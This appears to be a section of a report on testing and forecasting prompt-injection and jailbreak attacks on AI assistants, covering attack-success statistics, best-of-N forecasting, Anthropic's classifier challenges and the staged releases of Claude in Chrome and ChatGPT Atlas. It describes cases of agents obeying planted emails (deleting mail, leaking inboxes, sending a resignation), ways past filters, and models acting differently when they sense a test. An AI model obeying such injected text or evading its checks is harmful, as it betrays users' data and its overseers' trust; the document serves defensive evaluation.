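A large number of successful attacks may be one attack in many wordings. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), who also compared fixed and adaptive attacks, found signs of this in *PIPETTE*. They ran two automated attack programs on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to resist each collection, then attacked both copies with three unfamiliar methods. The most successful method worked in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other.

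The researchers' explanation is that a program that finds a working trick keeps reusing it. Both programs had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. The evidence is suggestive at best. The difference was 19 cases against 11, out of 40 chosen for being vulnerable. In the other three set-ups it was only one or two cases, and in one of those it went the other way. A large collection does no harm if it is varied, since a third program, which the researchers rewarded for finding new techniques, produced both the largest collection (8,299 attacks) and the best-protected models.

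The company can check for repetition by having people sort a sample of successful attacks by technique. If the number of attacks keeps rising while the number of techniques stays flat, the search has stopped finding new techniques. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* recommends asking vendors how many distinct techniques they tested. *PIPETTE* used an LLM for part of this sorting and did not check its ratings against people's.

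Automated graders can count failed attacks as successes and miss attacks that worked. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model earned high scores by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand for this sort of error. Jain and colleagues warn that their checks could miss a password that the model disclosed while refusing, and could record a failure when the model approved code that it had already repaired. For the email assistant, a grader that looks for the wrong delivery date would miss a summary that gives the right date but adds that the supplier has cancelled. Testers tend to examine successful attacks and ignore failed ones, so someone should read a random sample of both.

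An attack success rate can also be low because the assistant stops completing tasks, as happened with the injection detector in AgentDojo. Under one attack in the *PIPETTE* tests, PromptGuard let only 0.24% of injections succeed, but the agent it protected completed just 16% of its users' tasks. A model trained with the researchers' own method let 1.43% succeed and completed 58% of the tasks. Jain and colleagues checked for this problem by sending ordinary requests to defences entered in an open competition. For the median team, 96.6% of these requests got a helpful answer on the first attempt.

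Testers may know less than a real attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of the time without information on how the defence worked. When they gave the search the published paper and code, it soon found a way to behave differently in each of MELON's two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. They recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. If informed testers do much better than uninformed ones, the defence depends partly on secrecy, and the company should assume that attackers will learn how it works.

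An average can hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results as defenders in the contests run by Jain and colleagues. But in a scenario about protecting a password, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 further contests and GPT-5.4 in six. A company whose product handles passwords could not have learned of this difference from the overall rates.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with real mail. A test mailbox can look artificial if it holds a dozen tidy emails from invented companies and the same attacker's address appears in every scenario. It is uncertain how much this affects prompt injection results. The company can measure the effect on its own assistant by running the same attacks in an artificial mailbox and in copies of consenting employees' mailboxes. If the attacks work more often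 in the copies, the artificial test underestimated the assistant's vulnerability. If the model writes out its reasoning, the company can also search it for remarks that the situation looks like a test. The absence of such remarks proves little, because written reasoning may omit things that influenced the answer.

### A test plan for the email assistant

The company's testers attack a complete copy of the assistant, connected to test mailboxes that can't send real mail. They choose scenarios from the rows of the threat model so that easy and popular attacks don't take up the whole budget. The budgets here are invented.

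| Test | Testers | Access | Budget | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | The company's engineers | None needed | 500 scenarios, five runs each | All the runs are complete |
| Automated search | One engineer with an attacking model | Half the searches see what a customer sees, and half also see the filter's score | 40 scenarios, three starts at each level of access, up to 200 tries per start | The attack succeeds or the tries run out |
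| Experts | Two from the company and two from outside | Design documents, code and filter settings | 30 days of work, plus ten for retesting | The 30 days are over and the last five produced no new technique |
| Open competition | Anyone who registers | What a customer sees, plus a description of the defences | Three weeks and $20,000 in prizes | The end date arrives |

The search could take up to 48,000 tries, which would cost $4,800 at ten cents each. The company should hold the competition only if the assistant has passed the first three tests, because otherwise the company will pay participants to find faults it already knows about.

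The team should decide what counts as a successful attack before testing starts. If the attacker wants to send an email, the attack succeeds when that email reaches the confirmation screen, since users approve nearly everything they see there. If the attacker wants to produce a false summary, the attack succeeds when a person who reads both the email and the summary judges that the summary would mislead the user.

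The requirements for launch then depend on the harm:

- If any attack gets past a fixed rule, such as the ban on attachments, the company does not launch until it has repaired the rule.
- If testers can repeatedly get private mail into a draft to a stranger, the company must block that route with code. For example, the assistant could lose access to all other emails once it has opened one from an unknown sender. A better filter would not be enough, given how the published ones fared.
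- No fixed rule can catch every false summary, and a target of zero would keep the assistant off the market for good. The company could require the assistant to show the original sentence beside every date and bank detail, and then use the measured success rate to judge whether the remaining damage is acceptable.
- The version that meets these requirements must also complete at least 85% of harmless requests and 75% of requests under attack. The filter that removes a flagged email and continues would pass, with 88% and 79%.

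If the assistant fails, the engineers repair it and the experts use their ten remaining days to attack the repaired version, starting with techniques that the engineers haven't seen. The automated search also restarts from scratch, because its earlier attacks were suited to the old defences. If the assistant fails a second time for the same reason, the company should remove the function concerned instead of paying for a third round. For instance, it could launch a version that summarises email but can't send any.

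## Turning test attacks into a forecast

Even if the repaired email assistant passes its tests, some attacks will still work against it. The company can estimate how many will succeed each month by multiplying the number of attacks it expects by the share that succeed. That share comes from the tests, but one set of results can give several very different values for it.

### Attempts, scenarios and attackers

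Suppose ten testers each attack the same 40 scenarios 25 times, for 10,000 attempts in all. Sixty attempts succeed, spread across eight scenarios and six testers.

| Unit | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Scenario | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| Attacker | 6 | 10 | 60% |

All of these rates are correct, but giving the testers more time will raise the rates per scenario and per attacker, even if the assistant stays the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that equal numbers of attempts may also have used very different amounts of computing.

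The success rate per attempt depends on what testers do after a success. If a tester resent a successful email 500 times and it worked half the time, the rate would rise from 0.6% to about 3%, even though nobody had found a new attack.

The company should use the rate whose unit matches its count of attacks. If it expects 100 hostile emails a month, it needs the rate per attempt and should expect 0.6 successes. If it expects 100 attackers, each as persistent as a tester, it needs the rate per attacker and should expect 60 of them to succeed at least once. Multiplying 100 emails by the rate per attacker would overstate the number of successes a hundredfold.

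### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

chance of success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, an attacker who makes 90 tries has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, even without getting better at attacking.

An experiment that CAISI published in January 2025 shows where this formula fails. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to attacks in AgentDojo. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

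Trying each of CAISI's five attacks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every try had had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 straight failures would have been less than one in a billion, and the average would have been practically 100%.

The tries had unequal chances of success because some attacks were much harder than others. For example, five attacks with success rates of 95%, 85%, 65%, 40% and 0% per try have an average rate of 57%. After 25 tries, each of the first four has almost certainly succeeded at least once and the last never has, so the average is 80%. These rates are invented to match CAISI's two averages, and the real ones were probably less extreme. The ordinary task in which the testers hid an attack may also have affected its chance of success.

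The average also doesn't show how dangerous each success is. One of the five attacks with a high success rate made the agent download and run a malicious program, which could enable many other attacks. The email company should therefore make a separate forecast for each row of the threat model, as with its filter's miss rate.

When success rates differ between attacks, putting their average into the formula makes the result too high, and the error can grow with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, applied to the 4.7% rate, predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

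### How many attacks a test needs

To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, the company needs to run about 300 distinct attacks with no successes. This is the rule of three again, applied to attacks instead of sessions. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks. If one attack succeeds, the company needs about 470 in total to support the 1% claim.

Some statistical software gives a misleading answer when nothing succeeds. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, repeatedly draws new samples from the test's own results. If those contain no successes, neither does any of the new samples, and the software reports a range from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, notes this problem in one of its results and gives the exact upper limit as 3.6%. That is the usual figure for 100 trials without a success. (The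 rule of three gives 3% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

The 300 attacks have to be distinct. Running one email 300 times measures that email very precisely and provides almost no information about others. Rewordings of one attack come somewhere in between, and survey statisticians have a formula for such cases:

effective number of attacks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of attacks, m is the number of wordings of each technique, and r is the correlation between the results of two wordings of the same technique. Suppose the company tests 30 techniques in ten wordings each. If r is 0.5, the 300 attacks provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones, and if none succeeds, the company can claim only that the success rate is below about 5.5%. If the wordings of a technique always succeed or fail together, r is 1 and the 300 attacks provide only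 as much evidence as 30.

The claim also covers only attacks like those tested. A larger sample of the old attacks would have measured their 11% success rate more precisely, but it would not have predicted the 81% success rate of the new attacks that CAISI's red-teamers later wrote.

### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Making 10,000 attempts at every scenario would cost too much for most companies, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast the result from fewer attempts.

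Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models random variations of the same harmful request until one worked or the tries ran out. They used 159 requests and checked apparent successes by hand. The share of requests that succeeded within N tries, S, roughly followed a power law:

−log S = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to results for small N. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. A curve through those two points gives 62% at 1,000 tries and predicts 88% at 100,000. To test the method, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the result after 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

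Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar curve from the differences between requests. They assumed that each request has its own fixed success rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Their preferred formula starts from the share that has succeeded after n tries:

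share after N tries = 1 − (1 − share after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The number α comes from fitting the distribution, and a small α means that many requests are very hard to get through. If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the forecast is that 70% will have succeeded after 1,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues used the results of 100 tries to forecast the results of 1,000 in 12 combinations of attack method, model and automated grader, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. When they instead put each request's observed success rate into the independence formula, the error was 12 points, and the forecasts were almost always too low. If a request has failed in all 100 tries, its observed rate is zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. A company using the formula can therefore forecast too high a success rate if it averages over the requests first,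 or too low a rate if it treats each one separately.

Testers can also pick the wrong attack method if they try each one only once. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variations did worse than a specially trained attack program on the first try but overtook it by the 15th.

Later work disputes the shape of these curves. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that a beta distribution could not describe its results, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every try, others rarely, and many not once in 100. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law has no fixed exponent. In his data, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster and faster as the tries increased, so a forecast with a fixed exponent from a small test would overestimate the defence. His model has five constants. It gives each request a basic level of resistance, which each random variation raises by a different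 amount. He fitted the model to 100 variations per request and forecast the share that would still not have succeeded after up to 10,000. On two small models, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for Feng and colleagues' method.

Biroli tested only models that run on modest hardware, and in most of the experiments he added the random variation inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do. The measured rate of harmful answers also depended heavily on the grader. On the same answers from one model, one automated grader flagged 4.4% as harmful and another 0.3%. In a blind check, people agreed with 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. A forecast based on the first grader's flags would be wrong even if the curve was good.

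These methods predict what happens when attackers make more tries at the same goals. A company preparing to launch also needs to know what happens when the assistant receives many more different inputs than it did in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, and opens with the example of a model that behaves safely in a small trial but fails once it handles billions of requests.

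Jones and colleagues measure how often each input succeeds, including inputs that succeed very rarely. They take the ten highest rates, fit a line to them on a suitable scale, and extend it to estimate the highest rate in a larger collection. If p(n) is the rate that one input in n reaches, the line corresponds to:

−log p(n) = c × n^(−d)

For the email assistant, suppose that one hostile email in 100 succeeds at least 1% of the time and one in 1,000 at least 5%. Then −log p falls by about a third with each tenfold increase in n. If this trend continues, one email in 10,000 will succeed at least 14% of the time and one in 100,000 at least 28%. The company would expect fairly dangerous emails to exist even if it had not seen one.

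In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest success rate among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual rate 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. To save computation, most of these tests measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, which is closer to what an attacker sees, the average error was 17 percentage points.

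| Method | Fitted on | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 1,000 tries per request | 7,200 or 10,000 tries | 4.6 percentage points |
| Feng and colleagues | 100 tries per request | 1,000 tries | 1.7 percentage points |
| Biroli | 100 variations per request | Up to 10,000 variations | Factor of 1.2 in the share still resisting |
| Jones and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 requests | Highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 requests | Factor of about 50 |

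The methods can't be ranked by their errors, because the models, attacks and quantities differ. The factor of 50 is less serious than it sounds, since many of the rates in that test were tiny and the average error was below two percentage points.

All four methods assume that the later attacks come from the same source as the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study attackers who adapt, though real ones may, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve step by step. The email company can use these methods to decide whether to pay for a longer run of the same attack program, but not to forecast the success of a person who reads the assistant's replies and thinks of a new attack.

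### A clean test followed by a public one

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers went through both a private and a public test, which gives a rare chance to compare the two. The classifiers are filters that check what users ask Claude and what it answers, to stop it from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

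In the private test described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 people took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage records that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found a universal jailbreak. One report looked like a success, but a fault in the surrounding software had let through text that the filter had flagged. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

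From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a system with these classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people spent some 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

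The private test found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours. By the rule of three, that only puts the rate below about one in 1,570 hours. At that upper limit, 3,700 hours would produce about 2.4 universal jailbreaks, so the one that appeared was well within what the private test allowed.

This calculation treats the two tests as alike, but they used different questions, and the public demonstration probably used a later version of the classifiers that refused fewer harmless requests. Public participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, although in ordinary use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. The hours weren't independent, because people learned as they went. The result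 also depended on how long the demonstration ran, since no one got through in the first five days but at least one person did in the next two.

Anthropic kept attacking the design afterwards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that got past a filter reading only the answer, either by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or by disguising the answer. They therefore tested a filter that reads the answer together with the question. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

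| Version | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

A count of only two vulnerabilities is weak evidence that the second version is twice as good as the first. If both were equally weak, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in four. Nobody in the paid programme got a full set of detailed answers from the third version, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

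Cunningham and colleagues' final version, which also reads signals from inside the model, withstood more than 1,700 hours of test attacks without a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas the 2025 system had refused 0.38%. Its clean record is shorter than the prototype's and, taken alone, would rule out only success rates above about one per 570 hours.

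### What developers report for recent models

Some developers now publish prompt injection success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The figures show the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a test by Gray Swan.

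| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. A buyer who compared Opus 5's 0.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% would see a hundredfold gap, but on equal terms the gap is tenfold. The comparison also comes from the developer whose models did best in it.

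The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. This is a very good result, but by the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such scenarios, so calling the problem solved would require far more evidence.

The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 depended greatly on the setting and the safeguards, according to February 2026 figures reported by VentureBeat. In a restricted programming environment, every attack failed, even with 200 attempts and no extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of only about a quarter.

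The email assistant doesn't exactly match either setting. Its company can use published rates to choose which models to test, but should base its forecast on attacks against its own product.

### Expected incidents for the email assistant

The table applies three success rates to the 100 attacks a month assumed earlier. The 4% rate comes from the company's fixed attack set with the strict filter on. The other two, 0.3% and 17.6%, fall within the range of single-attempt rates that developers have published for recent models.

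| Success rate per attack | Successes expected per month | Chance of a month without any | Successes expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3 | 74% | 3.6 |
| 4% | 4 | 2% | 48 |
| 17.6% | 18 | Practically none | 211 |

If 0.3% of attacks succeeded, the company would expect about one successful attack every three months, and would have a 41% chance of seeing none in the first three months. If 17.6% succeeded, it would expect about one every other day.

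Attackers can move the assistant from the first row to the last without changing the assistant. The 0.3% is an average over many hostile emails, most of which hardly ever work, but an attacker who tests emails first can send only the one that worked. If each new email has a 0.3% chance of working, finding one that works takes about 330 tries on average.

That text may not work every time. Hughes and colleagues found that a jailbreak that had worked once worked again about 20% of the time when they sent it again. They tested jailbreaks on older models, but if injected emails behaved similarly, just reusing a text that had worked once would raise the success rate from 0.3% to about 20%. An attacker who also studies the assistant's replies and improves the text could do better.

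A few such attackers are enough to change the forecast. If a share s of the attacks have been adapted in this way and succeed 17.6% of the time, while the rest succeed 0.3% of the time, then:

overall success rate = (1 − s) × 0.3% + s × 17.6%

If one attack in ten is adapted, the overall success rate is 2%, and the company should expect two successes a month instead of 0.3. The number of attacks would probably rise as well, since an attacker whose text works has a reason to send it more often. If one attacker sent such a text to 1,000 users, about 176 attacks would succeed.

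The company should therefore calculate one forecast from its fixed attack set and another from its adaptive tests, and state how many attacks a month both assume. It must then decide whether it could accept the higher figure. Eighteen misleading summaries a month might be tolerable if users can see the original sentence beside each date. If the attacks would instead leak eighteen mailboxes a month to strangers, the company should not launch, even if the forecast from the fixed set is only 0.3.

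## Releasing in stages

Both of the company's forecasts assume 100 attacks a month, but no test before launch can confirm that figure. In a staged rollout, the company releases the feature to successively larger or less trusted groups, with conditions for each step. It can then learn how often attacks happen, and what attackers try, while a successful attack can still reach only a few people.

### What each stage can reveal

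The table assumes that each person uses the email assistant 50 times a month and that one session in 100,000 includes an attack.

| Stage | People | Sessions a month | Attacks expected a month | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 | Whether the assistant does its job, and how often the filter stops harmless mail |
| Invited testers | 2,000 | 100,000 | 1 | How it handles mail from other trades and in other languages |
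| Opt-in preview | 10,000 | 500,000 | 5 | What strangers do once they can get an account |
| General release | 200,000 | 10 million | 100 | What attackers do when many users are within reach |

Each stage changes who uses the assistant as well as how many people do. Invited testers bring unfamiliar mail, but the company chooses them, and a responsible company leaves out the people with the most to lose, who are also the people a thief would most like to rob. In an opt-in preview, fraudsters and security researchers can sign up and practise on their own mailboxes. Most of the other volunteers have probably read about the feature and will watch what it does. General release adds people who never asked for the assistant and may not recognise odd behaviour.

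Three months of the preview would include about 15 attacks. If 17.6% of attacks succeed, the company should expect 2.6 successes, with a 7% chance of none. If 4% succeed, it should expect 0.6, with a 55% chance of none. Seeing no successful attacks would therefore be some evidence against the 17.6% forecast, provided that someone would have noticed a success and that attackers are as interested in the preview as they will be in the finished product, which they probably aren't.

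### Why a preview may be quiet

Suppose a criminal has a list of a million email addresses and would need to spend $2,000 developing an attack that works on 4% of the assistant's users. Each mailbox he breaks into is worth $50 to him. During the preview, 100 people on the list have the assistant, so he would get four mailboxes, worth $200, and lose money. After general release, 10,000 people on the list have it, so he would get 400 mailboxes, worth $20,000. He breaks even when about 1,000 people on the list use the assistant. Below that number, the company sees no attack from him, even if its defences are weak.

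Attacks may therefore arrive suddenly, and the number of attacks per session can rise as the number of sessions grows. Someone who finds a working attack early also has a reason to save it, since using it on a few preview users would give the company a chance to fix the fault. More powerful features also attract more attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) notes that an agent becomes a higher-value target as it helps its user get more done. Attackers' interest in a preview that can only summarise mail is a poor guide to their interest in a version that can send it.

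This reasoning applies to attackers who want many victims. A spy who wants one executive's mail doesn't care how many other people use the assistant, and may attack as soon as that executive starts using it.

The company can make a small preview worth attacking by paying enough for reports of successful attacks. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* reports that researcher Gal Weizman found the same type of flaw in five AI browsing products and received $7,000 each from Google and the maker of Comet, $5,000 from Microsoft, $900 from Opera and $600 from Anthropic. The flaws differed in severity, so the sums don't show which company values such work most. But a $600 reward would not persuade many skilled people to spend a month attacking a product with few users.

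### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, is one of the better-documented staged releases of an AI agent. It can use the accounts its user has logged into, including email.

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced the first stage of the browser extension's release in August 2025, for 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's most expensive personal plan. Anthropic asked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked the extension from financial, adult and pirate sites, and the extension asked for permission before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data. Anthropic wanted to observe real browsing and real attacks, which it said internal tests could not fully reproduce.

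Anthropic had already tested 123 attack cases from 29 scenarios. Without mitigations, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. New mitigations reduced the success rate to 11.2%. These tests ran in an autonomous mode that asks for fewer confirmations than the default, so a careful user of the default settings would have been somewhat safer. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the mitigations reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

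In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension as a beta to everyone on the same plan. The beta reached all paid plans on 18 December, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026) reports that general release followed on 26 August 2026. Every paid plan already had access, so this last step changed what the extension could do more than who could use it. The extension adopted auto mode, the classifier-based approval from Claude Code, which let Claude take many actions without asking.

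Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two other defences: training on a growing library of attacks, and probes that scan web content for signs of injection and warn Claude. The table lists the results Anthropic published during the staged release.

| Test | What was tested | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Pilot version without mitigations | 23.6% |
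| 123 cases, August 2025 | Pilot version with mitigations | 11.2% |
| Automated adaptive attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 with the pilot's safeguards | 7.6% |
| Automated adaptive attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| First test, as rerun for general release | Opus 4.5 with probes | 0.00% |
| First test, as rerun for general release | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 without probes or classifier | 0% |
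| Stronger test, August 2026 | Opus 4.5 alone | 17.6% |
| Stronger test, August 2026 | Opus 4.5 with the probes of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Stronger test, August 2026 | Opus 5 alone | 3.8% |
| Stronger test, August 2026 | Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 with probes and classifier | 0% |
| Stronger test, August 2026 | Fable 5 with probes and classifier | 0.3% |

Anthropic retired the first test because newer models had reached 0% on it, so it could no longer distinguish between them. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks for the new, stronger test. Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 probes scored 0% on the old test and 16.7% on the new one. The scores differed because the testers had found better attacks, not because the product had become more vulnerable.

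Which defence helps more also depends on the set of attacks used. In November 2025, the improved safeguards cut the success rate against an older model, Sonnet 4, from 10.7% to 2.0%, and replacing that model with Opus 4.5 only lowered it to 1.4%. On the stronger test, the safeguards of that time made almost no difference to the success rate against Opus 4.5, and replacing the model with Opus 5 reduced it much more. A company that relied on the November results would have spent its money on safeguards rather than on changing the model.

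Anthropic measured its own product throughout, and its methods changed. Extended reasoning was off for the November results and on for the later ones. The model that graded the November attacks was no longer available, so Anthropic used a more capable grading system and had people check the successful attacks. It says this produced fewer false positives. Its notes suggest that the November figures came from an early form of the test it later retired. If so, the fall from 1.4% to 0.00% for Opus 4.5 may partly reflect the new grading and settings.

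The rates on the stronger test also count only attacks that reached the model. Claude sometimes never opened the page with the hostile text, most often with Opus 4.5, so the 17.6% rate makes that model look more vulnerable to planted attacks, relative to the newer models, than it was.

According to @IT, the stronger test had 129 scenarios, and Anthropic ran each one ten times per configuration. Fable 5's 0.3% would then be about four successes, if nearly all the attacks reached the model. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found them all in low-severity scenarios. The red-teamers had written the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, so Opus 5 and the new classifier were tested on a fixed set of attacks. The zeros don't show what would happen if someone practised on the released version.

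### What the year of staging taught

Anthropic could have hired professional red-teamers to write stronger attacks before it had any outside users, so the rise from zero to 16.7% came from better testing and had little to do with the year of staging. The fall to 3.8% came with a newer model, so staging helped by giving Anthropic time to train one before it let the extension act more freely.

Real use may have contributed some attacks to Anthropic's library. Anthropic lists real-world monitoring as one of the library's three sources, alongside automated attackers and outside red-teamers. But it doesn't describe any attacks found this way, or say how many there were, in its announcements of the pilot, the beta and the general release, so readers can't tell how much monitoring contributed.

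A rough calculation suggests that the pilot alone supplied few serious attacks. If 1,000 people each had Claude read 50 randomly chosen web pages a day, it would read 1.5 million pages a month. At the rates Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, Claude would encounter about 12 injections a month, but one that tried to steal private data at most about once every 80 months. Including email would change that estimate, but nobody knows by how much.

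Staging did bring in outsiders, who found faults that the published attack tests weren't designed to find. The Cloud Security Alliance describes ShadowPrompt, a pair of ordinary software flaws disclosed in March 2026, when the extension had three million users. The flaws let any website give the extension instructions as though the user had typed them. Training a model to distrust web pages would not help much, because the instructions appeared to come from the user. Anthropic fixed both flaws. Researchers bypassed its partial fix for another flaw, ClaudeBleed, within a day, but the Alliance says that this one is closed too.

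Other reports took longer to have an effect. According to TechRadar (2026), the security company Manifold Security checked version 1.0.80 of the extension on 7 July and found that two flaws it had reported months earlier could still be exploited. Anthropic had released eight versions in the meantime. One of the flaws let simulated clicks start built-in tasks such as reading the user's Gmail. Its severity score was 7.7 out of 10 under the default settings and 9.6 if the user had let Claude act without approval. The same flaw therefore becomes more serious when a later stage gives Claude more autonomy.

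In August 2026, the month of the general release, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described attacks by the security company Zenity in which a user only had to ask Claude to summarise recent email. A hostile message could then make Claude send the contents of the inbox to the attacker and share the user's Google Drive files with them. Zenity had reported its findings in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classed them as "informative", and SecurityWeek described them as still unpatched. The release announcement doesn't mention these attacks, so it is unclear whether the new classifier stops them.

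### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI took a much larger first step with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. It launched Atlas worldwide on macOS in October 2025 (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas*, 2025). The agent, the riskier part, was available only to paying subscribers, according to Futurism. Users could run the agent without access to their accounts, and a "Watch Mode" was meant to keep them attentive on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also had a system for detecting and blocking attack campaigns quickly.

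Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* says that within hours of Atlas's release, demonstrations showed that a few words in a Google document could change the browser's behaviour. When Atlas was just over a week old, ITPro's *Cyber researchers have already identified several big security vulnerabilities on OpenAI’s Atlas* reported a flaw that let attackers plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. These early attackers were researchers, who gain attention by breaking a famous new product. Criminals have different incentives, so the speed of the demonstrations doesn't show how soon thefts would follow.

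Two months after launch, OpenAI released a security update because its own automated attacker had found a new class of attack. The attacker worked much like Nasr and colleagues' automated search, but it also had access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. In one test, when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, an email planted earlier made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

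OpenAI says this attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outsiders' reports. So, as with Claude in Chrome, a major improvement in the tests came from a better attacker rather than from watching users. OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the update, or a count of real attacks.

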